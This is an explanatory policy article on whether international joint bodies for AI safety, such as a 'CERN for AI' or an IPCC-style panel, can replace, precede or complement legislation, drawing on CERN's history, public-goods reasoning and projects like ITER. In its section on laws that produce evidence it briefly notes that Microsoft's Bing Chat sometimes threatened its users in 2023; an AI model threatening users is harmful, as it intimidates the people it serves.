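# International joint institutions for AI safety as an alternative or complement to legislation

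## What is being proposed, and what would it replace?

A joint institution for AI safety is a body that several countries fund, staff or govern together to find, measure and reduce the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm. Some people want a laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. Others want a panel of experts who publish regular assessments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, or a network of government testing institutes. These proposals share the premise that some of the danger crosses borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, gives the examples of systems that can reinvent dangerous chemicals or write malicious software. It argues that a country's own rules may fail to protect even that country, because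 the misuse or accident can start somewhere else.

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model can be at the frontier one year and outdated and widely available the next. A developer is the company or public body that trains such a model. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. It produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a stolen copy is both a commercial loss and a security problem.

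An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. How much outsiders can test depends on the model access the developer gives them, which can range from sending queries to inspecting the model's weights. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can design evaluations with query access alone, but need the weights to study a model's inner workings, though perhaps not the weights of the newest model.

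### Who is bound, and who enforces

In the familiar approach, a legislature makes binding rules, regulators add detail, and courts and public authorities enforce both. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes as a comprehensive product safety law.

A treaty binds states, and it usually reaches companies only when member states pass their own laws. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States signed under President Biden, requires signatories to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give it effect (quoted in McBride and Thierer, 2025, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*). It leaves the choice of measures to each signatory.

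Voluntary commitments are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. Leading developers made a set of them at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

A joint institution differs from all of these because it is an organisation, not a rule. Its founding agreement does bind its members, mostly to fund it and to accept how it makes decisions. CERN's convention, for example, makes it an intergovernmental organisation with a council in which each member state has one vote. But an agreement between governments to run a laboratory places no duty on private companies, so a developer can ignore the laboratory unless a law requires otherwise.

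| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Companies and people within the legislature's reach | Regulators and courts |
| Treaty | States that join; companies through domestic law | Other members, sometimes an inspectorate; domestic authorities against companies |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, in law | Nobody; a broken promise costs reputation |
| Joint institution | Member states, on money and governance | Its governing council, against members; nobody, against developers, unless a law or treaty adds that power |

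The last row explains a lot of confusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an international institution that inspects nuclear sites. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for an institution plus the treaty and domestic laws that would give its inspectors access, while people who ask for "a CERN for AI" may be asking for no new rules.

### The idea from 2017 to 2026

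The earliest calls had more to do with science and competitiveness than with danger. In 2017 Gary Marcus, a US cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed a CERN for AI that would share its results globally, bring in scientists from many disciplines and fund ambitious basic research. Stix (2021), a survey of AI policy in the European Union, lists him as the proposal's only advocate. In 2018 European researchers published two open letters calling for cross-border AI laboratories, named ELLIS and CLAIRE, mainly because they worried that Europe was falling behind. The idea of an expert panel also dates from 2018. France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which eventually became the Global Partnership on AI, and the policy researcher Nicolas Miailhe argued for a large, worldwide group of experts to help prepare for global governance.

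Proposals surged in 2023. Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI, OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful systems, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for a safety agency founded by treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies, and most of the prominent ones date from that year. In late October the G7 countries released a nonbinding code of conduct for developers, and in early November delegations from 28 countries pledged cooperation at the UK's AI Safety Summit, as OODA Loop reported. Governments then built more modest institutions than those proposed. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada each set up an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and usually has no power to make rules, and these institutes began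 signing cooperation agreements with one another.

By 2025 and 2026, much of the writing had narrowed to the United States and China. Leading scientists from China and the West were already meeting in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares to the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. In June 2026, China Daily (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Washington thought the two countries could take practical steps to reduce shared risks without broad trust. The two governments also renewed their dialogue on AI in 2026, although Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, noted that China had not yet set out a clear public agenda for it.

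### The jobs such a body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that might be needed internationally. Four fall under science and technology (research, consensus, development, distribution) and four under rulemaking and enforcement (standards, implementation, monitoring, control of inputs). Their descriptions also make it possible to sort the functions by how much law each one needs, though they do not do so themselves.

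| Function | What the work consists of | Does it need legal force? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Studying dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour; finding training and deployment methods that reduce them | No, except to compel model access |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Expert assessments of what is known | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | No, unless nobody else may build them |
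| Distribute and enable access to AI | Supplying systems, training people, building infrastructure | No; contracts will do |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for development, deployment and regulation | To write them, no; to make them binding, yes |
| Support implementation of standards | Helping governments and developers apply them | No |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates, licences | Little for self-reporting; a lot for inspections and licences |
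| Control inputs | Managing or tracking models, compute and data | Yes |

So the division between what needs law and what does not nearly matches the division between the two groups.

Safety research is, up to a point, the easiest job to do without law, but private developers hold the models. Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but doubts how much this promise means without hard regulatory requirements behind it. McBride and Thierer, who oppose any binding AI treaty, report that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models. The obstacle is probably real, since an institute that favours regulation and two opponents of treaties both describe it, though they draw opposite lessons from it.

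Standards can spread to some extent on their own. Many states follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think it is in their interest. For states that need more persuading, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting imports of AI from countries that lack an international certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the UN's civil aviation body has not certified. This could work, but an import restriction is itself a law that a national legislature or ministry would have to impose.

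Monitoring ranges from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspectors visiting large data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get countries to agree to it. The working example of input controls in 2023 was purely legal, consisting of American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

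Joint development would also require law. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an international project would still need an international ban everywhere else, because it would otherwise have no time to be careful. Its authors are not neutral, since they do not believe that anyone can build such AI safely at present, jointly or otherwise. But the point about time applies to any project that plans to go slower than its competitors.

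Ho and colleagues group the functions into four model bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build consensus, an AI Safety Project would do research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would develop and distribute systems. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would take on all four rulemaking functions. They also rate each function against the goals it might serve. For "ensuring safe development and use", setting standards and supporting their implementation each get a "yes", while safety research gets a "maybe". These ratings are specialists' judgements from 2023, not measurements, but they give little support to the hope that a research laboratory could replace legislation.

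### Three meanings of "instead of legislation"

People who want a joint institution "instead of legislation" may mean that it should replace law, come before it, or work beside it, though "instead" is the wrong word for the last. A parliament considering an AI bill would need to respond differently to each proposal. If the institution replaces law, the parliament can drop the bill. If research comes first, it should delay the bill and have some idea of which findings would end the delay. If the two belong together, it should pass the bill and fund the institution.

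Full replacement of legislation is the boldest of these claims, and a published defence of it is hard to find. The closest is an opinion piece by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) wants China and the US to cooperate, "maybe not on AI regulation", but on research and data. He suggests that they track incidents together, test each other's models for misuse in joint exercises, and study how to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. He expects no common rulebook, and there is some precedent for this, since countries never agreed on a single treaty for genetically modified crops, gene editing or stem-cell research, and each wrote its own rules.

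Each wrote its own rules, though. Castro says countries can deal with unsafe self-driving cars, biased algorithms and deepfakes through domestic regulation and liability. He would do without shared international law. For the cross-border dangers he cares about most, his plan would only produce knowledge about them. If a joint exercise found that a model can help someone design a biological weapon, only a national law or the developer's own good sense would keep that model off the market.

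Opposing treaties does not imply supporting a joint institution, either. McBride and Thierer argue that illiberal states would ignore or cheat on any AI treaty, and that the United States would be foolish to bind itself. Instead of a treaty, they propose continued American leadership in AI, and their support for international cooperation goes no further than calling dialogue between countries wise. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that its author keeps meeting people who think AI treaties are impossible and law is no longer the right venue for controlling AI. As reported, their view sounds more like despair about law than an argument for a laboratory. The author disagrees with them, and lists laws that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have passed in the past three years.

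In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that research should come before regulation, although the title suggests it should replace regulation. He proposes what he calls a research-regulation cycle, in which researchers study the risks, their findings are turned into policy recommendations, and regulation puts the recommendations into effect and funds the next round of research. He wants an international research body that can "inform and incite regulation", and he treats regulation of any new technology as inevitable. He objects to rules that arrive before the evidence, and to governments that put more effort into designing the ideal regulator than into research.

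Chatham House argues for having both a joint institution and legislation. It considers a CERN for AI credible but says it would not replace national and local regulation, partly because some risks appear only when someone puts a model to a particular use, and a laboratory that studies models may never see them. On this account, the laboratory and the law do separate jobs and can work largely independently.

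Other proposals tie joint institutions much more closely to law. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls for a treaty that would restrict AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, this time including China, would decide whether a model is safe. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate with the institutes. The institutes' scientific findings would have direct legal consequences, giving the testers power that CERN's physicists have never had.

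## Why put joint research before regulation?

Kevin Frazier, a US law professor, makes the fullest argument for putting research first. In 2024, he warned that a legislature that acts without studying the risks may write laws that soon go out of date or damage the technology itself. He thought governments were already making this mistake. A US Senate working group had asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but offered few specifics about studying risks. The EU had passed its AI Act without, in his view, addressing the need for such research.

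He expects regulation to come anyway, since people discover a technology's dangers by using it, but nothing similar prompts research. Looking for hidden or unexpected dangers rarely earns a company money, so somebody has to decide to fund it. The researchers also need expertise and independence.

Frazier thinks state and national bodies fall short on all of these. Risk research needs data and compute, and private companies hold most of both. Meta planned to spend billions of dollars on compute, while the US National Science Foundation had $140 million for six AI research projects, only some of them about risk. Skilled people are also scarce, since companies hire them away from universities and no single country has them all. A national laboratory may have to serve national goals, which might make foreign experts hesitate to join and its commercial users want to keep results secret.

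An international body could draw funding from many governments and hire from any country. With no trade or state secrets to guard, it could also publish its methods. However, Frazier's best argument for pooling resources supports a CERN for AI, which he doubts would work in practice. He considers a panel like the IPCC more realistic, but such a panel mostly reviews other people's studies and needs far less compute than a laboratory.

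### The car-safety example

Frazier's main precedent for the research-regulation cycle is the crash test. In the United States, insurers and local and state governments collect information on accidents. They pass it to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' own research body, and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Experts at both use the accident reports to design crash tests that expose weak points in cars, and publish the test methods and results. Regulators then update the safety standards and the rules on reporting crashes, and the next generation of cars goes through harder tests. The insurers' institute does this work with fewer than ten core engineers and scientists, who have worked there for decades on average.

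In this example, research and regulation fed each other, but research did not come first. By Frazier's account, the institute appeared only after the dangers of cars had become obvious. For decades before that, governments based rules on accident reports that often left out why a crash had happened or how bad it was. Insurers began testing when they saw that safer cars would mean fewer claims. Better laws followed, and evidence that those laws saved lives gave the government a reason to do more research itself. Frazier wishes that somebody had studied the risks properly when the Model T came out.

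The findings also needed a regulator to take full effect. An insurers' institute can publish a bad score, which may deter buyers and give the manufacturer a reason to fix the car, but the federal regulator can set a standard that every manufacturer has to meet. Published scores alone would probably do less for AI than they do for cars, because people who buy an unsafe car are likely to be in it when it crashes, whereas much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people who never chose it.

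Both organisations are also American, so the car example supports the idea that research and rules can improve each other within one country, but provides no evidence that the research has to be international.

### CalCompute and the National AI Research Resource

Frazier examines two American proposals to show that national bodies are inadequate. One was CalCompute, a public research cloud in the California bill SB 1047 that would have given academics and startups the computing power for advanced AI work. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, promoted CalCompute as a help to innovation and small businesses. The bill allowed private donations, and Frazier feared that donors would put conditions on their money. He also doubted that California would open the cloud to researchers from the rest of the world.

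The National AI Research Resource was a much larger plan to give American researchers computing power, government datasets and expert help. According to Frazier, a task force that Congress created proposed $2.6 billion upfront and a little under $1 billion a year after that. The resource would serve about 19,000 users working on some 2,300 projects, which he considered a small community. He expected it to take several years to start, and he expected Congress to steer its users towards commercial innovation, since the task force wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI.

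These criticisms are fair, but both proposals aim to spread computing power more widely, so it is not surprising that neither seems suited to risk research. The national AI safety institutes would be a better comparison.

An international body may not be independent either, because it has many governments to please instead of one. Ho and colleagues point out that hiring experts for it may not be worthwhile, because this would take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Until a joint laboratory trains new researchers, it mostly changes where the existing experts work.

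### Who pays for safety research?

A stronger reason for joint funding is economic. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates the inputs of safety research from its results. Compute, money and talent are limited, and their owners can withhold them. The knowledge they produce is closer to a public good. A company may keep a new way of making models more robust to itself for a while, but others tend to learn it eventually. Because the company pays the whole cost of safety work and gets only part of the benefit, it does too little. Countries are also tempted to let others pay.

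Here is an invented example. A safety research project costs 100, and its results are worth 30 to each of ten states, or 300 in total. The project is clearly worth doing. But look at the choices facing any one state:

| What happens | What the state pays | What it gains | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It funds the project alone | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| All ten share the cost equally | 10 | 30 | 20 |
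| The other nine pay and it withholds its share | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No state will fund the project alone, and each would rather the others paid. If all ten states reason this way, the project goes unfunded, although sharing the cost would have left each of them 20 better off. A joint institution whose members have agreed to pay a fixed share can solve this problem.

The project may not need all ten states. It is worth 30 to each of them, so four could split the cost of 100, paying 25 each, and still gain 5 each, while the other six would gain 30 each without paying. If the four know that no other state would replace one that left, none of them benefits from leaving, because the remaining three would have to pay 100 for something worth 90 to them and would give up. On these numbers, a small group of willing countries could start without waiting for the rest of the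 world.

Real safety research differs from the example in ways that could strengthen or weaken the case for a joint body. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may have enough at stake to pay for a public good by itself. If one of the ten states valued the project at 120, it would fund it alone and no joint body would be needed. They also warn that some safety work makes models more capable. A state that gained 30 from the results but lost 40 because a rival had them too would prefer that the project not happen.

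Even where the arithmetic favors joint research, it justifies sharing the cost, not delaying a law until the results are in. A law could even create and fund the joint research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also argues that safety research is probably undersupplied, because its benefits spill over to others and most of its costs come at the start. It says that public grants remain essential, but that a government could also require AI companies to carry insurance. If they had to buy it from a mutual, an insurer that they own together, they would in effect be joining a shared safety research venture.

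### Borders, speed and methods nobody has found

People who favour joint research often point out that AI risks cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several parts of the world, argues that even countries and companies that see themselves as competitors have an interest in doing some safety research together, such as work on how to evaluate risks and verify claims.

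AI's cross-border nature is a good reason to cooperate, but treaties and common standards are also forms of cooperation. Frazier has since used the same premise to argue for national law. In February 2026 he co-wrote an op-ed that, according to UT Austin School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*, used it to call for federal regulation instead of separate state rules.

History does not clearly favour starting at the international level. Blomquist and colleagues write that nuclear safety grew mainly out of national regulation. The Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States and only later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path from local problems to international rules. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling a problem global from the outset can blur who is responsible for it, even though a few states and developers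 have most of the power to make AI safe.

Another argument is that legislatures are slow. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told a session on AI safety coordination that AI advances much faster than traditional policy cycles. Once it is running, a joint laboratory can change its plans without a vote in parliament, but founding one requires several governments to agree on money, staff and control. Legislatures can also partly make up for their slowness by passing a general law and letting a regulator update the details, as happens with car standards.

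The best argument for putting research first is that a law cannot require a safety method that nobody has found. If no one knows how to stop a model from helping to design a weapon, requiring developers to use the right technique is useless. A legislature could still ban the release of such a model, but it would need a test for which models are dangerous, and developing that test is also a research problem. The argument applies only to rules that depend on missing knowledge, and many rules do not.

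### Laws that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base their criticism of research-first policy on their distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

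Companies hold much of the evidence and have good reasons not to share it. In early 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the choices that caused them. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may read what they wrote to a jury. An international research body could offer companies money or prestige for their records, but it could not order them to hand the records over.

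Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for rules that would produce evidence whatever the risks turn out to be. Developers would register their frontier models with the government, report on risk assessments and serious incidents, and commission outside assessments. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. The first goal is a public institute to study risks and evaluate systems, which a single government or an international coalition could create. Casper and colleagues therefore want much the same research as Frazier, but with legal powers to gather evidence for it.

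Their February 2025 comparison of six countries and the EU also undercuts Frazier's complaint that governments were putting regulation ahead of research. Britain, Canada and the United States had already put research first at the national level, since each had a public institute and none of the other fourteen measures in force. The institutes had to rely on developers' goodwill, and McBride and Thierer reported that some companies refused the institutes early access to new models.

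Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that the paperwork would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. The second reply is convincing. The first works well for registration but less well for outside assessments, which take more time and money. Even if the rules apply only to very large models, a new company may struggle with a cost that a large company would hardly notice.

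### When research becomes a reason to wait

A call for more research can also be a way to avoid rules. Casper and colleagues recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades saying the science was too uncertain to justify action. They compare a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress on smoking with a similar-sounding 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI bill, SB 1047. The members wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, also arguing that policy should rest on empirical evidence.

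People who make similar arguments may have different motives, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that those who want evidence-based AI policy are a varied group. They are harsher about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers which argued that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Frazier's paper appeared in a series funded by the Knight Foundation and Meta, though it discloses this and states that neither had any say over topics, authors or editing. The charge of deliberate delay does not fit Frazier well, since he wants research that leads to regulation. The weakness in his position is that the 2024 paper does not specify how much research would be enough.

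His later writing gives a better defence of waiting. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, September 2025) argues that early rules can do lasting damage. They may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and so discourage newcomers who would have built something better. They also tend to stay on the books long after anyone remembers why, since "laws, like zombies, are hard to kill." The difficulty of repealing a mistaken rule is a large part of the reason to wait for the evidence.

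He proposes a national remedy. His draft bill would stop US states from regulating AI development for three years, apart from approved exceptions, but would let them regulate how people use AI in schools, hospitals and policing. State laws would run as experiments, with clear aims, measured results and an expiry date, and a federal standards agency would collect the lessons. This moves him closer to his critics than he may have intended, because if a well-designed law is an experiment, regulating is one way of doing research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the governance of many past technologies developed this way, with regulators experimenting and industry adapting.

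However, the same bill would block state laws that require safety tests of advanced models, and such tests are a source of the evidence he wants. Frazier responds that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so California's testing rules would in effect govern the whole country. That is a reasonable case for a single federal testing rule, but until Congress passes one, his bill would reduce testing. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) also asks Congress for a federal framework that would temporarily override state laws while legislators work on a lasting national approach.

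### How much of the 2024 premise still holds

Frazier called for research first because he thought AI was at an early stage and too little was known about its risks. By 2026 this was only partly true. The Singapore Consensus presents itself as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that 29 governments back, so countries now have a shared account of the risks. Frazier also sounded more certain by 2025, when he stated as fact that AI tools available to bad actors had reduced the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. He took this as a reason for the United States to stay ahead in AI, but if the danger is already here, it is hard to argue that too little is known to write a rule about it.

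Knowledge of how to address the risks is further behind. In August 2026, the scientists in Singapore were still listing areas that needed more investment, and they wanted faster work on safety and evaluation methods. This is a reason to fund joint research now and to be cautious about laws that would lock in one technical method. It is not a reason to delay requiring registration or incident reports, because neither depends on safety or evaluation methods.

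The research will probably never be complete, because developers keep releasing new frontier models and findings about an old model may not apply to its successor. A delay for research therefore needs a fixed time limit, such as the three years in Frazier's 2025 bill, though Congress could extend that limit.

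## What do CERN and other large scientific projects show?

CERN is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory because it is the best-known case of governments jointly funding research that none could afford alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in 1950. The founding treaty came into force in 1954.

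Twelve countries founded CERN, though some accounts say eleven and Frazier gives both numbers. Seifert's timeline in *All sounds good except when you look* explains the difference. Eleven countries signed a preliminary agreement in early 1952, and twelve ratified the treaty itself. CERN had 20 members by 2006, according to Schukraft's *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*. Slovenia became the 25th in June 2025, after its parliament passed a ratification law, which the country's official gazette published with the treaty text (Uradni list, 2025).

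### The rules that hold CERN together

The treaty sets modest aims and precise limits. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, the members collaborate in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may have nothing to do with military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The preamble to the original text (FCDO, 1960) narrows the subject further, to research on high-energy particles. Each government therefore knew what it was funding, and none had to worry that another member would keep results secret.

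CERN's members pay according to their national income, averaged over the three latest years, and the programmes they take part in. For the start-up period, the *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* fixed each country's percentage for 1955 and 1956 in advance.

Frazier thinks the members' behaviour mattered as much as the formula. They agreed to raise their contributions automatically each year. They let a member that fell behind pay later, as Greece did during its debt crisis. Some pay from their foreign-policy budgets, which politicians cut less often. They also gave up the idea of a "fair return", a guarantee that a country's industry will get contracts worth roughly what the country paid in.

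Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one from the government and one from the scientific community, who share a single vote. Germany's vote counts the same as Slovenia's, whereas the International Monetary Fund gives more votes to countries that pay more. A simple majority settles most questions, although the council aims for consensus and usually reaches it. The council also appoints the director-general, usually for one five-year term and a year in advance, so that the new head can learn the job from the old one. A scientific committee, whose members are chosen on merit regardless of nationality, advises the council.

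Chatham House sees this structure as protection against both companies and governments, because no single member can take over. It cites the council's decision in March 2022 to suspend Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine.

The hardest part of CERN to copy is that several members mothballed their national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. That made CERN the place where European particle physicists had to be. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries now work on its experiments, and 170 data centres in 36 countries analyse the results. In 2012 its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted almost fifty years earlier.

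### Frazier's doubts

Frazier admires all of this, but he has doubts about a CERN for AI, starting with how much CERN's founders had in common. They were close neighbours with shared values and historical ties, and they acted when the will to create international bodies was probably stronger than ever. *New CERNs for a fractured world*, in CERN Courier, similarly describes the people involved as mostly Western Europeans from one discipline, some of them Nobel laureates who could persuade diplomats. An AI body would need to include more countries, and probably the AI companies too. Frazier points out that even allies such as the United States and Japan struggle to share sensitive research. US law bars Japanese nationals from some of it, and deeper cooperation would require changes to Japanese law.

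CERN's twelve founders included Yugoslavia, a communist state, and West Germany, less than ten years after Germany had occupied several of the others. Despite these differences, it seems to have been enough that they all wanted the same machine and none could build it alone. The second condition does not hold for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because each can train frontier models without the other's help. Canada, Britain and South Korea are in a position closer to that of the European countries in 1953.

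Frazier's next reason is that particle physics is remote from weapons and markets, whereas defence ministries already want AI and governments treat it as a source of wealth. He cites South Korea's plan to become one of the top three AI powers, France's spending on national "champions" and the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. Countries with such aims are unlikely to hand over their data and experts.

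He is right about AI, but CERN's distance from the bomb was partly its founders' doing. In the early 1950s, "nuclear research" did not sound harmless. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece on the EU's use of the CERN label, says the twelve countries wanted control of nuclear physics and atomic technology to protect their economies and sovereignty. They then chose the area of research with the least military use and wrote that limit into the treaty. The founders of an AI laboratory could try something similar, for example by studying how to test models and leaving others to train better ones. That limit would be harder to maintain, because a test that shows how a model can help make a weapon also shows somebody how to use the model for that purpose.

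Frazier's last reason is that CERN had a clear mission. Physicists agree that they need another collider, even if they argue over its size, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what a joint laboratory would do. It might only evaluate models that companies submit, or it might also look for ways to make them safer. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel want tools that measure how much misinformation exists and how much of it AI produces. Frazier expects that each addition to the mission could reduce members' enthusiasm for the laboratory. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a forum post from within the field, similarly describes AI safety as lacking shared infrastructure, a common goal and a foundational science.

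This weakness is real, but founders can fix it by choosing a mission and writing it down. The Singapore Consensus shows that scientists from rival countries can at least agree on a list of research priorities. CERN's members were able to sign its founding agreement while many questions in physics were still open.

The most serious difference seems to be that private companies already have better equipment than a joint AI safety laboratory would, which Frazier mentions mainly as a matter of cost. When CERN opened, no company owned or wanted a particle accelerator of that size, and physicists went there because it had the equipment. Chatham House warns that some researchers may not want to work behind the frontier. A budget like CERN's, a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, would not let the laboratory match companies that spend many times that on data centres.

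An AI laboratory would be easier to equip than CERN. AI chips are standard products that a laboratory can buy in batches, so it could start with a small computing cluster and add to it. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade. In 2006 Schukraft expected the collider to start in 2007, but it first ran in September 2008.

### Several laboratories under one name

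*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes four versions of a "CERN for AI". The most general would supply computing power to any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and share the benefits. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to problems such as clean energy and medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems. Frazier's objections apply more strongly to some versions than to others, because military and commercial rivalry is a much bigger obstacle to training frontier models together than to funding medical research.

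RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) also starts from the confusion over the term. It reviews CERN's history and sorts other scholars' proposals into five concepts. It proposes comparing them with the five forces model, a business strategy tool that the Harvard economist Michael Porter published in 1979.

Porter wanted to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. He looked at how hard existing firms compete, how easily new ones can enter, whether customers can use something else instead, and how much bargaining power suppliers and buyers have. Where these forces are strong, a firm keeps little of the value it creates. RAND suggests that the same questions can help show which version of a CERN for AI might deliver the most value and what coordination problems it would face.

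The method is easiest to follow with an example. The judgements in the following table are an illustration and do not come from RAND.

| Force | CERN | A joint safety laboratory | A joint frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | Weak: nobody runs a comparable collider | Moderate: companies and national institutes want the same staff | Strong: companies offer competing models |
| New entrants | Weak: a new collider takes decades | Strong: a small team can do useful work | Moderate: training is expensive, but rich companies keep trying |
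| Substitutes | Weak: few other ways to get the data | Moderate: expert reports, tests by national institutes | Strong: commercial and freely downloadable models |
| Suppliers | Moderate: many firms can bid for most contracts | Strong: developers control access to their models | Strong: few companies make advanced chips |
| Users | Weak: the physicists have nowhere else to go | Strong: developers can ignore the findings | Strong: customers can go elsewhere |

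CERN faces unusually little pressure, which may explain its longevity better than its voting rules do. A joint developer of frontier AI would face pressure from every side.

The result needs more careful interpretation for a safety laboratory, because Porter's model describes firms that want to keep the value they create, while a public laboratory exists to give it away. If a university team enters the field and finds a better way to test models, the laboratory's members should not mind, so new entrants and substitutes are not much of a worry. Suppliers and users are a concern, since a laboratory that cannot get models to study, or whose findings nobody has to act on, creates less value for anyone. A law that required access to models, or required developers to respond to findings, would weaken both forces, which the laboratory could not do by changing its own constitution.

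### Three more projects and a cancelled one

People who use CERN as a model have picked a single, successful case. Other large scientific projects have had more mixed results.

| Project | Who agreed to it | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France | Seven members, by a 2006 treaty | About €5 billion expected in 2006; managers added another €5 billion in 2024 alone | Unfinished; research due to start in 2034 |
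| International Space Station | Fifteen governments, by a 1998 agreement | About €100 billion, by the European Space Agency's estimate | Continuously crewed since November 2000 |
| Human Genome Project | Public funders and laboratories in six countries, without a treaty | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Finished in April 2003, two years early |
| Superconducting Super Collider | The United States alone | About $2 billion spent | Congress cancelled it in October 1993 |

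ITER grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It shows that the big AI powers can agree to build something together, but the way they divided the work is also a warning. The members wanted to learn how to make a fusion reactor, so most of them contribute mainly by making parts in their own factories. South Korea and Europe, for example, split the work on the nine sections of the main reactor vessel. In 2022 ITER's managers disclosed defects in vessel sections and cooling pipes. The repairs further delayed a reactor that was already years behind the 2006 plan, under which it would have started in 2016.

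CERN's members avoided much of this when they gave up on a fair return. An AI laboratory would not need custom-made reactor parts, so it should escape the worst of ITER's engineering trouble. But governments would still have the motive behind that trouble. They would want data centres on their own soil, contracts for their own companies, and a chance for their own people to learn the methods.

The rival countries in ITER also had little to lose by sharing, because commercial fusion power was, and probably still is, a long way off. AI already earns money. Commercial competition is growing even in fusion, where Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company founded in 2018, plans to have its own experimental reactor running years before ITER. A joint AI project as slow as ITER would be studying systems that everyone else had stopped using.

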